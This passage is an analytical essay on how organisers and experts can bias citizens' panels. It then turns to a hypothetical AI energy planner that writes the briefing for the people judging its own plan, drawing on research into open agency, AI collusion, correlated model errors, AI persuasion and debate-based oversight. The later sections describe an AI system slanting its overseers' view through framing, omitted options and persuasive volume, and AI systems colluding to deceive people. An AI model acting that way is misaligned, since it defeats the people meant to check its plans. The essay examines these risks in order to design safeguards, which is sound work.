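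Newig names five ways experts exert influence. The right-hand column illustrates each with an imagined panel on the care robots.

| Route | How it might work on a panel |
|---|---|
| Framing effects | Every speaker treats the robots as an answer to staff shortages |
| Deference to authority | Members accept a professor's view on privacy because she is an expert on motors |
| Unequal information | Only the manufacturer knows how often the robots drop people |
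| Agenda-setting | The programme has a session on cost and none on loneliness |
| Mediation by facilitators | A facilitator writes "safety" on the flipchart when a member says "dignity" |

Questioning corrects some sources of bias better than others. A panel member can ask a professor what she knows about privacy, or object to a word on the flipchart. Unequal information is harder to correct, because a witness can answer every question truthfully and still withhold whatever nobody thought to ask about.

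According to Newig, these routes matter most when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and the selection of experts is opaque or lacks diversity. When organisers allow long deliberation, bring in competing experts, protect members' freedom to reach their own view and use neutral facilitators, members consistently reinterpret what experts tell them and judge for themselves. This could explain why some researchers describe panels as tools of an elite and others as empowering, since they may have studied events of different quality.

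A panel on a new technology meets one of the unfavourable conditions by definition, and one that lasts only a weekend meets two. The favourable conditions probably also tend to occur together, because a well-funded assembly can afford more weekends, more experts and better facilitators. That makes it difficult to tell from a set of mostly separate events which of these conditions helps panels correct one-sided information.

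Druckman and Nelson's results suggest that competing experts matter more than extra time. Groups whose members had all read the same article kept its slant after discussion, while the slant disappeared in groups whose members had read different articles. Extra weekends would help a panel that used them to call new witnesses or read material the organisers did not supply. A panel that spent them rereading the same briefing could become more confident in it.

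## Safeguards against biased briefing and expert selection

Panel members who have all had the same briefing can rarely tell what it leaves out, so organisers need someone else to check it for omissions. Organisers also need protection from the bodies that pay them. Parry (2024), in *Holding this space*, interviewed 25 people who design and run citizen panels for a living, mostly in Europe and Australia. Several had worked for sponsors who tried to steer a panel, and the choice of experts and information caused particular friction. One sponsor threatened to withhold payment until it got changes to the members' final report. Most interviewees relied on experience and reputation to resist, which newcomers have less of, and only a minority had formal procedures. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common such pressure is.

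### Oversight panels

An oversight panel can catch bias that organisers overlook in their own work, but practitioners disagree about who should sit on one. Roberts and Lightbody want representatives of a range of positions, while the organisers of three English juries on health data, planned for 2021, wanted people with "no substantive conflicts of interest".

NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Data Sharing in a Pandemic Citizens' Juries* is a draft brief for a panel that reviews the juries' design and materials for bias. Members read 30 to 40 pages of design documents and discuss them for 90 minutes by teleconference. The director of the company running the juries then amends the design and tells them what changed. Members next meet for two hours to discuss the jury materials, including witnesses' slides, and the director makes a second round of changes. Finally, each member signs a questionnaire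 on how well the design minimised bias, which is to be published after the juries. The panel's role is only advisory, because the director decides what to change.

*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two three-day juries in Greater Manchester, each with 17 people. The juries considered whether a health service body should link patients' records for research and other purposes. Three overseers reviewed the design, and the organisers changed some materials as a result.

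The Health e-Research Centre's *Oversight panel bias questionnaire* (2016) contains the overseers' signed verdicts. Two were fully satisfied that the design had succeeded, but the third, Sarah Clement of the Information Commissioner's Office, was only partially satisfied. One witness described the benefits of the records, another said that creating them was legal, and a third concluded that patients' consent was unnecessary if regulation was strong. The jury's charge added that the body would share records only in a good cause. Each statement might pass a check on its own, but Clement thought that together they could make it difficult for jurors to consider answering "no". One of the witnesses she criticised worked for her own office, so even this panel had ties to the people it was checking.

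Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was fully satisfied, though he thought opponents of wider data use might be at an "argumentative disadvantage". He did not consider this bias because it probably reflected the wider public debate. Clement saw a similar tilt but reached a different verdict, so a panel's approval depends partly on what its members mean by bias.

The tilt may not have affected the outcome. No juror chose "no" on the questionnaire, either before any witness had spoken or at the end, though four members of one jury voted no on the second afternoon. Because both juries had the same overseers, the study shows that overseers can find a slant but not that oversight changes verdicts.

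Overseers with opposed interests have a stronger motive to look for missing arguments and often know where to find them. But the method fails if one side stays away. In South Australia, a reference group with members from business and environmental organisations advised on witnesses for the 2016 jury on nuclear waste storage. The head of Business SA, one of those members, called anti-nuclear groups "reluctant participants", according to InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016). The Conservation Council took part, but its head publicly criticised the process.

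When a key party refuses to take part, as environmental groups did in the British nuclear consultation, cancelling would give every interest group a veto, but going ahead leaves a panel whose approval means little to the missing side. A reasonable compromise is to invite another group with similar views, pay someone independent of the sponsor to assemble the absent group's case from its publications, and tell the panel who refused and why. Members could then read the absent group's arguments but not cross-examine the group. Groups might refuse less often if the organiser promised in writing to print their objections alongside the briefing.

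### Open calls and witnesses chosen by the panel

An open call for evidence or witnesses, like the one before the 2012 online discussion of GM food, can reach people the organisers do not already know. The organisers still have to sort the replies, which takes time, and they still decide which ones to use. Organisations with paid staff can also respond more easily than individuals, such as villagers living near a fish farm. No researcher seems to have compared a witness list drawn from an open call with one compiled in the usual way.

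Letting members summon witnesses reduces that discretion. In the South Australian jury, 350 members each received five red stickers to put beside the witnesses they wanted. DemocracyCo, the company running the jury, then added three more witnesses. Its chief executive, Emma Lawson, said she had compared the jurors' choices with questions they had written earlier. They had picked nobody to explain the financial modelling behind the proposal, and their choices left gaps on regulation and on radiation and health.

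One juror, Brett Aylen, said the facilitators had wanted more pro-nuclear witnesses, and he felt "a little bit manipulated". He would have found the additions more acceptable if DemocracyCo had said beforehand that it might make them. From the other side, an opinion piece in InDaily (2016) objected that the four critics on the economics panel were not specialists in nuclear economics, and that the jury had heard only one view of what Aboriginal people thought.

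Both Lawson's gaps and Aylen's suspicion could come from the voting method. Sticker voting selects the most popular witnesses, who may not be able to answer every question. Jurors could instead choose at least two witnesses for each of their questions, under rules published before the vote. This would take longer, and Roberts and Lightbody found that lack of time and money usually kept participants from deciding the scope of the evidence.

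Members can also protect a panel by rejecting what they are given. One of Parry's interviewees said that panellists soon become "better defenders of the process than we are". That is plausible when a sponsor tries to rewrite their report, because they can see it happening, but they are less able to guard against a fact missing from their briefing, which they may not notice.

### Drafts, change records and a final review

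If organisers publish drafts of the briefing, outsiders who know the subject can point out errors and omissions before the panel meets. A record of every change, with its date, author and reason, lets readers see whether small edits keep favouring one side. The 2007 nuclear handouts had neither published drafts nor a record of changes. Keeping the record takes little work, but finishing the materials early enough to publish them is difficult. None of the Scottish wind farm witnesses sent their slides in advance.

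Some organisers publish the final versions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *What evidence did the Jury consider?* makes a jury's written materials available, and the organisers of the patient record juries put their detailed design documents online. Publication helps critics find a slant, but it can't benefit the panel if it comes after the event. According to Parry, only a minority of practitioners publish material such as their process designs.

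A final review is meant to catch the kind of cumulative effect that Clement noticed. Someone who did not help write the materials goes through everything in the order the panel will see it and asks which answer it would lead a newcomer to expect. The organiser cannot make changes after this, or the review will no longer cover what the panel sees. The patient record organisers tested two witnesses and some activities on seven members of the public and then changed the design. A trial run like this can only partly replace the review, because people new to a subject are better at saying what confuses them than what is missing.

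Even good briefing materials leave questions that panel members think of only once they start talking. A second chance to question experts lets them return to a claim that seemed convincing the day before. Roberts and Lightbody suggest leaving room to recruit new witnesses for later days and having several witnesses answer questions together, which in some of their cases helped jurors see why the evidence conflicted. Much of the extra work falls on the witnesses, who are mostly unpaid. No study has varied the amount of repeat questioning, and it probably does little good if the experts who return all agree.

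### Two panels on AI

Organisers of recent panels on AI have used several of these safeguards. In March 2025 the Civic Data Cooperative, based in the Liverpool City Region, held a four-day residents' assembly to write a charter for data and AI. It asked what "trustworthy and beneficial" innovation would look like, not whether the region should want more AI. The steering group came from the cooperative, the regional authority, the health service and the University of Liverpool. Its members also spoke to the assembly, and the authority, the health service and the university were expected to sign the charter.

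In their independent evaluation, *Residents’ Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*, Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025) judged the assembly very successful but found problems with the evidence. The organisers had not finalised speakers' slides in advance, and they finished the second day's agenda only after the first day. The first day covered opportunities. The second, run by an outside organisation called Careful Industries, was meant to cover risks, but only half the tables considered them in any depth. The organisers added material on the third day, and the chair explained data protection and gave examples of untrustworthy AI. The evaluators thought someone else should have done this, to keep the chair independent of the content.

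Before the assembly, some stakeholders worried that members might want to go back to decisions made only by humans. Beckett and Fryer-Smith write that the positive attitudes of the first day's speakers prevented this. They treat the worry as resolved, but if they are right, the speakers' tone helped determine the verdict. At the start, 10 of the 36 members who gave a score expected AI to have a very positive effect on society, and at the end 28 of the 45 who gave a score did.

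In a Swiss citizens' assembly on AI, the organiser was also the main source of information. The AI centre at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, convened 40 people for four days in November 2025 and co-funded the event with a foundation. One of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the introduction to AI and spoke again on the second day. Members also heard from two national politicians and a CH++ speaker. A separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the process. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that members left with a more favourable view of AI. Their 20 proposals included lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as one of the examples.

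The members did not simply repeat their hosts' views, since they also proposed taxing companies whose AI causes lasting job losses and creating an independent audit body. Many may already have trusted universities, as 57% of people surveyed before the assembly trusted them to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, a panel that had learned about AI from a trade union might have ranked research funding lower.

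Recent guidance mostly covers how to frame questions. *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation* (Barnes, 2026) outlines how to write separate guiding questions for dialogue, deliberation and decision-making. Following that advice would not prevent an organiser from choosing every speaker from one side.

### Asking participants whether they felt steered

Members of both AI panels gave high ratings for impartiality. In Liverpool, 50 of the 52 people who answered agreed that the information was fair and balanced, and nobody disagreed. The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

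Such questions are easy to ask and can reveal a pushy facilitator. The patient record juries answered one at the end of each day. But jurors usually give high scores. The Jefferson Center's *Summary of Bias Ratings of Citizens Jury Projects* covers 37 projects between 1981 and 2019 in which jurors rated how satisfied they were that the staff had been unbiased. In 29 of them no juror was dissatisfied, and in the other eight at most 12.5% were. The staff may have been very fair, but the question was about their conduct, not the evidence.

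The measure is weak because people cannot report the absence of something they were never shown, such as the 25-year contract missing from the incinerator leaflet. They can raise concerns about what they did see, and some Liverpool members worried that the sample charters from elsewhere had steered them. The evaluators compared the charters with the final principles and disagreed. Nobody in the survey complained about the thin discussion of risks on the second day. The third day's additions may have satisfied respondents, or they may not have known what a fuller discussion would have included.

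Panel members can also rate a clumsy but fair briefing below a polished, slanted one. One juror on a panel about patient records took differences in the quality of the witnesses' talks as a deliberate attempt at manipulation. Organisers would learn more by showing members the strongest omitted material after the verdict and asking whether they should have seen it earlier.

### Comparing panels with different briefings

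The strongest check is to compare the verdicts of similar panels given different briefings that a fair-minded organiser could have chosen. For the gene-edited salmon, two teams could each write a briefing and pick five witnesses without seeing the other's work. One oversight panel would have to approve both packages. The organiser would then assign panels to the packages at random and keep everything else the same.

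The two patient record juries, which had the same witnesses and programme but different members, show why each briefing needs several panels.

| Question | Jury 1 (17 people) | Jury 2 (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The body may create the records | 17 | 13 |
| It need only publish its plans, with no choice for patients | 8 | 5 |
| If patients have a choice, they should have to opt out | 16 | 12 |
| Local authorities planning care homes may use the records | 10 | 6 |

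The juries differ by 24 percentage points on the first question. If they had received different briefings, an observer might have attributed the gap to the briefings when it came from the juries' membership or from chance.

The comparison uses *D*, the average share of members who approve the salmon in panels with briefing A minus the average share in panels with briefing B. Suppose each panel has 15 members, opinion is close to evenly divided, and members' final opinions have a correlation of 0.1.

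1. For 15 independent people, the variance of the share in favour is 0.5 × 0.5 / 15, or about 0.017.
2. The correlation multiplies this by 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.4, which gives 0.04. Shares therefore vary between panels with a standard deviation of 20 points.
3. With *G* panels per briefing, the standard error of *D* is √(2 × 0.04 / *G*).
4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, the standard error must be about 20 / 2.9, or 6.9 points. That requires 17 panels per briefing, or 34 panels and 510 people.

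Polling members at the start and comparing changes in opinion would reduce the number of panels needed. If this halved the variance, nine panels per briefing would be enough, or 270 people in all. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about four times as many panels, with or without the initial poll.

Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in 2025, so events of this size are possible, but a panel that sits for several days costs much more than a workshop. Sponsors also have little reason to pay for the comparison, because they want one answer and a large *D* would show that the answer depended on who wrote the briefing. Parry's interviewees said that the unpredictability of a single panel already alarms some sponsors. The ethical objection is weaker here than in an experiment with a one-sided briefing, because an oversight panel would have approved both versions.

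A cheaper check is to give a panel the second briefing after its verdict and let it vote again. This would probably understate the briefing's effect, because members may stand by a position they have just agreed on.

### Neutral organisers or declared partisans

Practitioners disagree about whether an organiser can be neutral. The draft brief for the 2021 juries says that nobody can eliminate bias but that organisers should find and reduce it. One of Parry's interviewees took a similar view, telling an authority, "It's not my job to engineer you an outcome," when it feared that a jury would say no and pressed for a "maybe".

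Other interviewees thought the limits set on a panel's subject already favour one side. One gave the example of a panel on climate change that was not supposed to question economic growth. A facilitator could run that panel with scrupulous even-handedness and still help protect current policy. Some of these practitioners want panels to challenge inequality and the distribution of power, much as the Prajateerpu organisers did.

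The organisers of the patient records jury tried to separate neutral from partisan evidence by labelling the witnesses and explaining the difference to the jurors. Two witnesses were to be impartial and keep to facts, one argued for wider use of the records, one argued for more patient control, and an ethicist gave arguments in both directions. But the labels left open which facts the impartial witnesses should present. A few jurors still doubted the impartiality of some of the information, and Clement listed both impartial witnesses' talks as part of the bias.

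Disclosing partisanship is a better safeguard for witnesses than for organisers. Members expect a one-sided case from a declared advocate, and they can put it to a rival witness. But a panel has only one organiser, and members who know the organiser is partisan still can't tell which witnesses the organiser left out.

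## An AI planner that briefs the people judging its plan

Suppose a coastal region asks an AI system to design its energy supply for 2045. The system proposes offshore wind farms, a hydrogen store and a new power line for £6 billion. Twenty officials and residents must approve or reject the plan. The same system writes the 12-page summary they read, lists two alternatives (a nuclear station and keeping the existing gas plants) and answers their questions in a chat window.

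On a citizens' jury, several people with different interests share these jobs. Here one system does them all.

| Input | In the energy case |
|---|---|
| Charge | The planner turns "cheaper, cleaner energy" into "Should we build this?" |
| Options | The planner picks two alternatives and leaves out insulating homes, which would cut the need for power |
| Briefing materials | The planner chooses the figures and what to put next to them |
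| Expert witnesses | The planner answers every question |

A slant could arise even if nobody intended to deceive. If the region's request mentioned only supply, the planner may never have considered insulation. If its developers trained it on people's ratings of earlier plans, the training would have favoured summaries that people liked. The reviewers are in much the same position as people at the 2007 nuclear events, where the ministry that favoured a policy made the final decisions about changes to the handouts on it.

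### Drexler's open agency

Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes dividing such jobs among separate systems. For the energy plan, this would work as follows.

1. The region describes its goals, and several AI models each propose plans, most of which people discard.
2. Other systems look for problems in the plans and compare them. People choose one with the help of this advice.
3. Specialised systems carry out limited tasks, such as surveying the seabed, each with a budget and a deadline.
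4. Further systems check progress and report to people, who can revise the plan.

Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that plans and acts on its own goals, and whose plans may be hidden from people. In an open agency, rival systems gain by exposing each other's faults, so people can get a reliable result without trusting any one system.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* addresses the common worry that capable systems would cooperate to deceive people. It lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, similar histories and objectives, free communication, and repeated decisions that all of them can observe. Designers can instead use many different systems, limit their communication and give them one-off tasks. His later summary, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that competitors, critics and monitors already have opposed roles.

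Drexler also points out that one powerful system could in principle fill every role in the model. The protection therefore depends on how much the systems in those roles differ.

| Route of influence | What separate systems change | What stays open if they share training or sources |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Little, because every planner gets the same request | A request about supply steers all of them away from insulation |
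| Options | No planner chooses its own competitors | All of them may overlook the same option |
| Briefing materials | A critic can point out omissions and challenge figures | The critic may rely on the same cost forecast |
| Expert witnesses | Reviewers can put one system's answer to another | Two systems may repeat one mistake, which then looks like confirmation |

The middle column follows from the design, and the last column is an inference from human panels and from tests of how AI models err. No experiment appears to have tested the whole arrangement with a group of human reviewers.

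Separation also does little about persuasion. If people choose among rival plans, the winner may be the one with the better summary rather than the better plan. One reader of Drexler's proposal raised the similar concern that the system as a whole will be under pressure to seek a larger budget even if each part behaves well.

### Systems that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

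Using a critic from another company would remove only a little of this overlap. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first set and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may come to rely on AI checkers just as the checkers' errors become more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tended to miss in the same direction on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

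A critic catches fewer of the planner's omissions when the two tend to overlook the same things. As a rough illustration, suppose each overlooks 10% of the considerations that matter. If their blind spots are independent, only 1% of considerations escape both. If the critic overlooks half of whatever the planner overlooked, 5% escape both. The critic still halves the omissions, but five times as many get through as the region might expect if it assumed independence. The real overlap could be higher or lower, because these researchers tested answers to set questions, and nobody seems to have measured how often two models leave the same thing out of a briefing.

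Asking more systems and taking the majority view may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the correct answers that were outvoted were probably lucky guesses, but reviewers may still learn more from seeing where the systems disagree than from a summary of what they agree on.

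### How talking to an AI changes opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion link persuasiveness to how much information a system supplies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In the main comparison, people rated their agreement with a policy statement, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The chats, which lasted nine minutes on average, changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

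The researchers randomly varied the instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, while telling it to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of change.

When told to supply facts, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Newer models may make fewer errors, but a reviewer who asks the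 energy planner about costs and gets 22 figures in nine minutes still cannot check them all.

In the experiment closest to the planner's case, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026, *Personalized to Persuade*) asked 407 people to consider a sensor-controlled flood barrier in a fictional city. In the scenario, a group of experts had recommended a budget to cover the barrier's risks, which would leave less money for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. With all four versions of the assistant, most of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

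Both sides offered only opinions, so neither had the right answer. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment does not show how many would have switched after hearing the same arguments from a person or after thinking again. The assistant also spoke last, and the experts could not reply. This makes the result weaker evidence about AI itself, but it matches the energy case, in which the planner answers all the questions and nobody responds to it.

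An opposing human expert might not offset the AI planner's influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Giving 43 of the debaters a coaching tool to practise against the AI reduced the gap only slightly. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, with replies of about 50 words after a minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words nearly instantly.

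Each person in that experiment heard only one side, so it does not show who would win if reviewers heard both. It also used debaters rather than engineers. But it suggests that the region should limit the length and speed of the planner's answers when an expert has to respond to them.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping assistant that listed sponsored products first did not significantly change what people chose. When the assistant promoted those products, 55.5% of people chose one, even though they had seen a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand. A notice saying that the planner wrote its own summary may therefore do little to reduce the summary's influence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on actions such as signing petitions. Supplying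 information changed people's attitudes but not their actions, so a change in reviewers' ratings would not necessarily change their votes.

### One adviser or two opposed ones

Researchers studying how people can supervise capable AI systems have compared two set-ups. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The energy reviewers are in this position.

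Early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two human debaters and 74% after hearing one human adviser. With AI, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one adviser, probably in part because the AI models of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges did clearly better with two AI debaters than with one AI adviser. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a fixed transcript, so there is some reason to doubt that questions alone would protect the energy reviewers.

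*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions of each kind. The single adviser argued for the true answer in about half of its sessions and for the false answer in the rest. The table combines the paper's subgroup figures to show the two cases separately.

| Advisers | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
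|---|---|---|---|
| One, arguing for the true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One, arguing for the false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Two, opposed | 448 | 63% | 70% |

When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, half of the judges who had started out right switched to it, and 37% of all judges ended up right. When a single adviser argued for the right answer, 84% of judges were right, compared with 70% when two advisers argued opposite sides. Judges would therefore do equally well with one adviser or two if the single adviser were right in about 70% of cases. If it were right in 90% of cases, judges would be right 79% of the time.

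So an opposing system harms the region when the planner is right, because it argues for a worse answer, but protects it when the planner is wrong. For a £6 billion plan that would be hard to undo, that protection may be worth the harm. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a reliable adviser as they did to this one. It also assumes that the opponent must always argue against the planner, whereas Drexler's critics could report that they had found nothing wrong.

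Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments. When two copies of one AI model argued opposite sides, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the gap between the two final scores.

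Carro and colleagues also had some participants talk in small groups after reading a debate. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but these discussions lasted ten minutes at most, and a panel has days.

Seven copies of one AI model became slightly less accurate at judging a debate after discussing it, though this could be chance. Mixed groups of seven AI judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy after discussion. These groups drew on five models and gave each judge a different invented background, so either the mix of models or the backgrounds could have helped. This supports Drexler's call for diversity among the systems that evaluate plans.

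A judge who hears two opposed advisers can still be swayed by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that changing how one side presented its case moved the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 points towards that side. Debate may also become less reliable as planners improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests on four games in which debate did best of several oversight methods, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

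### Where the comparison with lay panels holds and fails

Experiments with AI systems directly support part of the comparison. In these experiments, people changed their opinions after talking to a system that argued one side, and a single adviser who was wrong misled many people who had been right. The rest of the evidence comes from human panels and experiments on people reading articles. No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI planner can change a group's verdict by choosing the question or leaving out an alternative. The debate experiments and mock trials concerned questions of fact, while the energy reviewers have to weigh bills, views and jobs.

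A planner can give every panel member a different account, which an organiser can't easily do. It could talk to a pensioner about heating bills and to a union official about jobs on the wind farms. So far, tailoring has not made AI much more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Yazan and colleagues found that tying explanations to a person's work or hobbies made a neutral assistant less persuasive. But these were short conversations with strangers, and a planner that worked with the same reviewers for a year would have far more information about them.

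Tailoring would also leave the reviewers without a common briefing, an effect these experiments did not measure. This might help them, since discussion in Druckman and Nelson's experiment removed a slant only when people had read different articles. But those articles were slanted in opposite directions, whereas a planner could give 20 different accounts that all favoured its plan. The simplest remedy is to share every answer with all the reviewers.

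The planner may also know much more than any expert the region could invite to oppose it. Lay panels usually hear from a critic who understands the subject about as well as the expert on the other side. The energy planner, however, might have simulated the regional grid thousands of times, which no local engineer could repeat by hand. The debate experiments are of little help here, because the two advisers in each of the 2025 and 2026 studies were copies of the same model. An engineer might still challenge the plan effectively by spending weeks on three figures it depends on.

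In other respects the reviewers are better off than a panel. The region can automatically log the planner's instructions, sources, drafts and discarded options, so a critic could see whether the planner had considered insulation and when it dropped the idea. The region can also rerun the planner. If each run has a one-in-five chance of including insulation, 20 independent runs have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8^20) of including it at least once.

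An AI planner can write another briefing in minutes, while a jury's staff would need weeks. The region could ask for a second briefing that starts from bills instead of supply and test the two on separate groups of reviewers, as in the comparison of gene-edited salmon panels. This test would still need hundreds of people, because someone who has read one briefing cannot judge the plan afresh. AI reviewers would be a doubtful substitute, since in Carro and colleagues' experiments debate helped people but did not consistently help AI judges.

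Rerunning the planner can reveal an option that it sometimes drops, but an option it never generates will be missing from all 20 runs and from the log. Someone outside the system, such as a builder who insulates houses, would have to suggest it.
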